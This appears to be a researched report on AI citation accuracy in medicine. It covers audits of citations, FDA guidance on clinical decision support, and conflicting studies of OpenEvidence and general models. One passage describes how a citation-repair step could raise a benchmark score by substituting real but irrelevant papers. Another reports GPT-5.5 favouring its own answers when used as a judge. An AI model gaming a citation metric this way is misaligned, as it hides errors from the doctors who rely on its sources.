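An answer with three statements and two sources produces six statement-source pairs to judge, and the full test produced more than 40,000. Three doctors judged 284 of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time, which was higher than the doctors' average agreement with one another.

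When four models answered without web search, only 40% to 70% of their links worked. An internet archive had copies of at most 6.5% of the dead links checked, so most had probably never worked. GPT-4 with Bing search did not have this problem, but about 30% of its statements were not supported by any page it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

An unsupported statement can still be true, because an answer can include a correct fact but link to the wrong page. But the test was lenient, because it counted a statement as supported if any source in the answer supported it, even one attached to a different sentence. A statement compared with several pages therefore had several chances to pass by mistake.

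### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose a doctor asks whether a pregnant woman with long-standing high blood pressure should take low-dose aspirin. The model says yes, because aspirin lowers her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The answer is correct, but any of these invented references would be a bad one:

| Failure | What the reference leads to | How to notice it |
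|---|---|---|
| It does not exist | A PubMed number with no record behind it | Look up the number |
| It exists but is irrelevant | A paper on knee surgery | Read the title |
| It is relevant but says something else | A trial in which aspirin did not lower the risk | Read the results |
| It supports the claim, but not for this patient | A trial that found a benefit but excluded women with long-standing high blood pressure | Compare the participants with the patient |

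Software can easily check whether a reference exists, but checking whether it fits the patient requires knowing both the study and the patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance* makes a similar distinction and notes that citations, as usually displayed, often show only that a source exists. A reference can also pass all four checks and still be false, as the bixonimania preprints were.

### Audits of newer models

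Models that search the web rarely invent references now, but they often cite the wrong paper. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study in which Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search turned on. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

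Only 0.6% of the faulty references were entirely invented. In 77%, a valid PubMed number led to a different article. Some of these may cite the right paper with the wrong number, which wastes a reader's time but is not false evidence. The difference between topics only just missed statistical significance (P = 0.052), so Yesil Science goes too far in concluding that popular topics are as prone to errors as obscure ones.

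*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, tested whether cited papers supported the claims they were cited for. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. With Claude Opus as the judge instead of GLM, the share pointing to the wrong paper fell to 10.6%, so such figures depend considerably on the judge. The audit found no link between wrong citations and poorly grounded answers, so a well-grounded answer may still cite the wrong papers.

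The largest of these audits covers many subjects besides medicine. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected ten models' answers to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and compared 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to. They judged that 30.6% of the citations misrepresented the page and 27.1% led to an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question.

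Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented 42.3% of its sources. Claude Haiku's figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A hospital that judged a product only by how many official sites it cites could therefore choose one that often misreports them. The audit is incomplete, however, because the researchers could download only 58.3% of the cited pages.

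### Exact quotations

A reference to a 100-page guideline is hard to check even when it is right. A system could instead quote the sentence that supports each claim, so the doctor doesn't have to open the document. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on this task with 222 questions about four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes.

Every model received the same guideline sections and had to attach an exact quotation to each claim. Software checked that the quotation appeared in the cited section. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether the quotation alone supported the whole claim. The table gives results for eight models as percentages of all their claims. The last column adds claims for which DeepSeek V4 Flash found the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections the model had received.

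| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
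| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 made about three claims per answer, and its quotations failed to fully support about two of them. In most of these cases, the quotation supported only part of the claim. In one answer, the model wrote that a woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week of pregnancy. The quotation confirmed the dose and the benefit but not the starting week. Claude's longer sentences explain some of its low score, but it also scored lower than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length.

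Most of these gaps are missing evidence rather than medical errors. Overstatement is more worrying, because a doctor who skims the quotation could easily miss the difference between "may" and "should". Among claims with a quotation, Claude Opus 5 made the recommendation sound stronger than the quoted text in about 6% and applied it to too broad a group of patients in about 1%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were about 3% and 2%.

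Two of the researchers also judged 70 cases without seeing the software's verdicts, and their judgements closely matched the software's. But the conditions were favourable, because GPT-4o mini had written the questions from the guidelines, whereas real questions often have no clear answer in the documents.

### Checking and repairing citations afterwards

The further search by Zhang and colleagues is a simple way to repair citations. A second model receives the finished claim and the source text, and looks for sentences that support the parts the original quotation left out. For Claude Opus 5, this raised the share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. It helped the weakest models much less, which often had no usable quotation. Telling the models at the start to support every point of a claim also helped most of them, but still left some claims without full support.

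Shin and colleagues tested Chain-of-Verification, in which a language model checks the references after the text is written. According to Yesil Science, the method caught 60 of the 62 bad references in a sample of 270 that experts had judged, and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 good ones. If those rates held for all of Claude Opus 4.8's references, removing every flagged reference would cut the share of bad ones from 29% to about 1%. Someone would still have to find support for the claims left without a reference, or delete them.

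Repairing citations can also make references look better without making them more useful. Shi reports in *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* that a step for verifying and repairing citations raised one system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, pointed out that the test checks only whether the new references exist, not whether they support the text. A program could therefore earn a higher score by replacing an invented paper with a real but irrelevant one, even though the new error would be harder for a reader to notice.

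### Independent review under US guidance

In the United States, citations can affect whether a product counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software, meaning software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. The current guidance on the exemption is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

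- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Software that gives recommendations to patients does not qualify.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

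So that professionals can independently review the software's recommendations, the FDA recommends that developers identify the sources, including the date or version of a guideline, and explain in plain language how the software reached its recommendation. The software should also show how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and point out missing information. Software for urgent decisions fails the independent review criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review.

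At a town hall in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that products built on language models may meet the criterion if they sufficiently enable independent review. The official added that the agency has no specific recommendations on which usability tests would demonstrate this. The recommendations on independent review also set no minimum share of citations that must support their claims.

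A product could name a dated guideline beside every recommendation and appear to meet the criterion, even if a quarter of its claims went beyond the cited text. The doctor would then be reviewing something other than the basis for the advice. Repairing citations afterwards only partly solves this, because the new passage helps a doctor judge whether a claim is true but may have played no part in how the model reached it.

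Under the same guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This makes the review more important, because a doctor who sees only one option has no alternatives on the screen to prompt a second look.

The rules for products that do count as devices may also change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. Hospital and doctor groups replied that developers should be responsible for the tools' safety and performance because they are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The audits give this argument some support, since a developer can test thousands of citations before release,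 while a doctor can check only a few at a time.

### Whether doctors check the sources

In the interview study *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, US and Dutch doctors described how they check a model's answers. Some relied on their own knowledge or gut feeling, reread the answer, or asked the model further questions. Others looked at the references, and one chose the search tool Perplexity because it shows its sources.

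Gut feeling can catch a bizarre answer, but it is little use against a plausible one that was correct five years ago. Looking at the references can mean checking the quality of a source or checking whether it supports the answer. The doctors spoke of judging a source's reliability and methods, which would expose a clinic's sales page but not a mismatch between the answer and a paper in a good journal.

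Spot checks can easily miss bad citations. If three of an answer's ten citations are bad, a doctor who opens two at random has a 47% chance of finding both sound, and may then trust the other eight more. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which readers treated the mere presence of citations as proof.

The FDA's guidance defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the software raised no alert. The guidance says the bias grows when there is little time to consider other information. Its only reference for this is a 2004 aerospace conference paper on time-critical decision systems, which is weak support for a rule about software that writes fluent answers with citations.

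Interviews can't show how often doctors open a source, or how often a wrong answer with a respectable reference changes a patient's treatment. Researchers could measure how often doctors open sources from usage logs. To study the effect on treatment, they would need a trial in which doctors work through simulated cases with some deliberately wrong advice, and the advice comes with no citation, a bare reference or an exact quotation.

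## OpenEvidence and other search tools for doctors

Few doctors have a retrieval system built for their own department, and many more use a finished product. One of the most popular in the United States is OpenEvidence, a search engine for clinicians that writes an answer and cites its sources. UpToDate Expert AI does much the same for the reference site UpToDate. Since late 2025, researchers have repeatedly compared such products with general models like GPT and Claude, and their results conflict.

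### What the companies disclose

OpenEvidence is free to doctors and carries advertising. It takes its answers from peer-reviewed journals, according to *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026). *OpenEvidence Brings Hands-Free Medical AI to 860,000 Clinicians* (PYMNTS) lists the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* among OpenEvidence's sources. In January 2026, OpenEvidence described a central "conductor" model that sends each question to the most suitable of several specialised models. In July, it added source-quality labels based on GRADE, a common system for rating medical evidence, according to *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026).

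According to a comparison by Vera Health, a competitor, UpToDate Expert AI launched in September 2025 and draws its answers from UpToDate's own articles. It therefore resembles a search of a small, curated collection.

These descriptions leave out most of what determines how well a retrieval system works, such as how the software ranks passages, how many it adds to the prompt and what standing instructions the model receives. OpenEvidence has no public version number, so researchers who tested it in June 2026 could identify the version only by its date. A hospital therefore can't easily tell whether a published result still applies to the product its doctors use. Advertising pays for the service, and doctors have reason to ask whether advertising affects which sources they see. None of the comparisons below tested that.

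### Who uses OpenEvidence, and for what

A study published in *JAMA* on October 15, 2026 covers about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who sent OpenEvidence some 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Jeannot (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence*, a summary for Swiss doctors, that about 90% of users return from one month to the next.

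The researchers used a language model to sort the queries. About 52% concerned clinical decisions. Treatment accounted for 33.1% of all queries and diagnosis for 13.9%. Jeannot points out that most published tests of medical AI deal with diagnosis or examination questions. The tools' reliability on treatment questions, the type doctors ask most often, is therefore largely unknown.

Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions were outside the doctor's field, where a wrong answer is harder to spot. These figures may overstate the problem, since a cardiologist who asks about a diabetes drug may treat patients with diabetes every day.

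The study measured use, so it can't show whether the answers were accurate or helped patients. A high return rate means doctors find the tool worth using, but they would also return if they did not notice its errors. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. Those ties matter less for a count of queries than they would for a judgement of quality.

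### The *Nature Medicine* comparison

In June 2026, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine*. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general-purpose models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 500 MedQA questions, 500 conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench test, and 100 real queries from clinicians. The general-purpose models did better on all three.

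The most informative part of the study is the real queries, which clinicians had typed into the hospital's secure version of GPT during routine care. Twelve physicians, three per answer, rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The average scores appear in the study's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies.

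| System | Average score (out of 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the two clinical tools, which scored about the same as the free summary that Google shows above its search results. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they produced harmful content or hallucinations, so the lower scores are not evidence that the clinical tools were more dangerous. However, 100 queries are too few to detect a difference in rare errors.

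Some of the gap is in presentation, as OpenEvidence scored only 2.84 for clarity. If the overall score is a plain average of the four measures, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, closer to the general models but still behind them. UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the queries, which probably lowered its completeness score, though refusing is sensible when the collection doesn't contain the answer.

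The study compared complete products that differ in their models, sources, search methods and writing style. The general models had web search switched on, so the study didn't test retrieval against no retrieval. Irrelevant passages may have lowered the quality of the clinical tools' answers, as they did in the Yale evaluation, but the study can't separate that effect from the effects of the other differences.

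### The dispute over the study

The reviewers had already raised several of the objections that the companies later made. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the original manuscript, tested older models and included no ratings by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the answers on HealthBench, and GPT-5 came first. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the benchmark, the model that graded the answers and the model that scored highest.

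In response, the researchers added the real queries and replaced the grader with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This reduced the influence of any one company, but these were the same three general models that the study was testing. The reviewer still wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence and HealthBench to be supplementary.

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence called for a retraction and a public apology after publication. One of its objections was contamination, since models may have trained on the MedQA and HealthBench questions, which are public. This is a serious weakness of those two tests, but it doesn't affect the 100 real queries, which had never been public.

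UpToDate objected that the sample of real queries was limited and impossible to reproduce, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. The researchers had published their rating criteria and some sample questions but not the full set, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The queries also came from clinicians who had chosen to put them to GPT, so the sample may have favoured questions that general models answer well.

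The way the researchers obtained answers may also have biased the results. They typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand but reached the general models through an API, a connection for software. NOHARM, a safety test described below, evaluated some clinical products both ways. The products scored lower by hand every time, although the two rounds took place on different dates. Some of the gap reported in *Nature Medicine* could therefore come from the websites rather than the systems behind them.

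OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said that the researchers had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the hospital and the journal required. These statements don't settle what the journal should have disclosed. The 12 physicians did not know which tool's answers they were rating, which limits how much a researcher's interests could have affected their scores, even if the allegation is true.

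### A study with the opposite result

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the same month, found OpenEvidence ahead of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The general models again had web search. The study used 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence in one week. For questions from their own specialty, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written which.

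The main measure is the win difference:

$$\text{win difference}=\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, a win difference of 30.3 points. They rated the two about equal in the other 40%. The table gives each system's average win difference for accuracy against the other three, in percentage points.

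| Comparisons counted | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Only "much better" counts as a win | +9.6 | −12.6 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| The system's answer was the longer one | +35.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | +6.1 |
| The system's answer was the shorter one | +17.2 | −23.2 | −20.9 | −25.5 |
| Raters with no OpenEvidence account | +22.6 | −16.2 | −3.6 | −4.6 |
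| Questions from HealthBench instead | +14.1 | −8.0 | −9.1 | −2.9 |

OpenEvidence led in every row, including among physicians who had no account with it and on questions that did not come from its own users. But physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which probably explains much of why it came last.

It is also unclear how well the physicians could judge accuracy. Half of the ratings took about two minutes or less, and in that time a physician had to read two answers and compare them on five measures. That is enough time to notice a familiar error but not to look anything up. In the main analysis, the physicians did not see citations, yet they rated OpenEvidence 38.8 points ahead on the quality of its sources. They must have judged this from the text, perhaps from the guidelines and trials it mentioned. In a separate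 group that saw the citations, the lead was 59.3 points.

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection for the study, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers works for the company, although one of them, Anupam Jena, also led the *JAMA* study, which involved three OpenEvidence employees. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. These safeguards protect the analysis, but they can't correct for who took part. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey.

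Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers. The models' rankings mostly matched the physicians' on the best system but not on the order of the rest, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. These results are a further reason to give little weight to the HealthBench scores in *Nature Medicine*, which came from a panel of models.

In both studies, the questions came from users of the type of system that won. Clinicians may ask OpenEvidence for a quick fact and take a complicated case to a general model. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician and one of the NOHARM researchers, told Spichak that he does this. If others do the same, each study's result could be right for the kind of question it used. The studies also differed in their models, raters and scoring methods, so this explanation remains a guess until someone tests all the systems on a mixture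 of both kinds of question.

### NOHARM and a test of eight search tools

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since updated with newer models, gives evidence in favor of the clinical tools on a harder task. The test has 100 cases based on real written requests from primary care doctors to specialists at Stanford, plus ten variants of each case. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. Software then checked which of these actions a system recommended.

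In the resulting F1 score, a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one and three times as much as a moderate one, so a system can score poorly by missing a single urgent test, even if the rest of its advice is good.

Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The four clinical search tools had the lowest rates of these errors, and as a group they scored higher than the four best general models. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions.

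Retrieval may not explain the clinical tools' lead. When Wu and colleagues asked for complete recommendations in the prompt, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. The researchers suggest that the tools already contain carefully written instructions for giving medical advice. The prompt did not close the gap, but the general models' improvement shows that instructions can account for some of the difference between a general model and a product built on one. The test did not assess citations.

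According to Lazarus, Doximity Ask, an assistant from a professional network for doctors, came first in the July results. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, disputed OpenEvidence's score and objected to letting AI systems repeat a test, because they could remember the questions. Wu and colleagues had kept 70% of the cases private. They also trained a model to memorise the public cases, and it scored nearly perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the systems they evaluated showed that pattern. They found no statistically significant differences in severe errors among the four clinical tools, so ranking first is weak evidence that a tool is safer than the others.

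A smaller study, *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models’ Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026), also found the tools hard to tell apart. It put 12 questions to OpenEvidence, Undermind, Consensus, SciSpace, Elicit, MediSearch, EvidenceHunt and Scite, and found no significant difference in how many of the essential points each tool covered. No tool consistently covered them all. With only 12 questions, the study could detect only very large differences. ChatGPT compiled the list of essential points from the tools' own answers, so the study could not detect a fact that all eight had missed.

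### A perfect score on MedQA

In September 2026, OpenEvidence's model Darwin became the first to score 100% on MedQA, according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, while rival models scored 99.1% to 99.7%. MedQA's full English test set has about twice as many questions.

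Darwin answered two to six more questions correctly than those rivals. A model that gets 99.7% of such questions right would still answer 660 in a row correctly about 14% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that Darwin is better than the best of them. It does show that Darwin can apply standard medical knowledge to a written case when the right answer is among the options.

This test can't show how well Darwin finds and cites current evidence, which is what doctors use a search tool for. Three months earlier, OpenEvidence had criticized the *Nature Medicine* study for relying on contaminated tests, including this one. Darwin is also a research preview open only to partner institutions and researchers, not the model most doctors use.

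A company's best score may also differ from its public product's score. OpenEvidence had earlier announced a score of 100% on the US medical licensing examination, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. In the *Nature Medicine* study, the version on its website answered 89.6% of the MedQA questions correctly. The two tests used different questions and perhaps different models, but a hospital should expect a score closer to the one independent testers find.

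### Doctors' decisions and patients' health

A tool can give good answers without improving care, because a doctor may ignore the answer or may already have known it. Wu and colleagues tested this step in a randomised study of 101 US physicians, who worked in general medicine, family medicine or emergency care. Each wrote management plans for six of the NOHARM cases, two under each of three conditions:

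- **Conventional resources:** internet search and reference works, but no AI tools.
- **AI-assisted:** a chat window with GPT-5.4.
- **Any resource:** anything the physician chose, including clinical search tools.

Plans scored modestly higher under both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. Physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Their plans would have scored higher than both the originals and GPT-5.4's answers if they had added all of its recommendations, so the physicians' plans and the model's answers had different omissions.

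Part of the reason may be that physicians treat such a tool as a quick reference. Those who used the chat window sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Some may also have deliberately left out advice they considered unnecessary or someone else's job. The scoring rewards complete plans, but a busy doctor may prefer a short one.

This is good evidence that AI can improve a written plan, but only indirect evidence about search tools, because the study did not assign anyone to OpenEvidence or a similar product. Physicians could choose one when they were allowed any resource, and OpenEvidence (2026) announced that they had chosen it more often than all other AI chatbots combined. Only some of the tools were associated with higher scores, and since physicians picked their own tools, the better performers may simply have preferred certain products.

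*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenEvidence's advice on how urgently a patient needs care. The tool's errors tended towards too much caution. An earlier test had found that ChatGPT Health, a product for the public, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. Too much caution is safer than too little in an emergency, but it can send people to hospital unnecessarily. Like NOHARM, the OpenEvidence test assessed advice and did not follow any patients.

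A registered trial compares OpenEvidence with ChatGPT as research tools for working through cases. Its secondary outcomes are speed and confidence in the decision, neither of which measures whether patients did better. In July 2026 Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there was not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Rodman replied, in effect, that nobody expects a reference work to improve outcomes. That is fair for a tool used to look up doses, but doctors now send OpenEvidence tens of millions of questions a month, many about what treatment to give.

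Better evidence about OpenEvidence's effects on patient care may soon be easier to collect. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, the company began offering free integration with the electronic records of every US health system. The integrated version can show evidence in the context of a patient's record, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026). A hospital group could introduce it in a few randomly chosen departments at a time and compare prescribing errors, readmissions and deaths there with those in departments still waiting for it.
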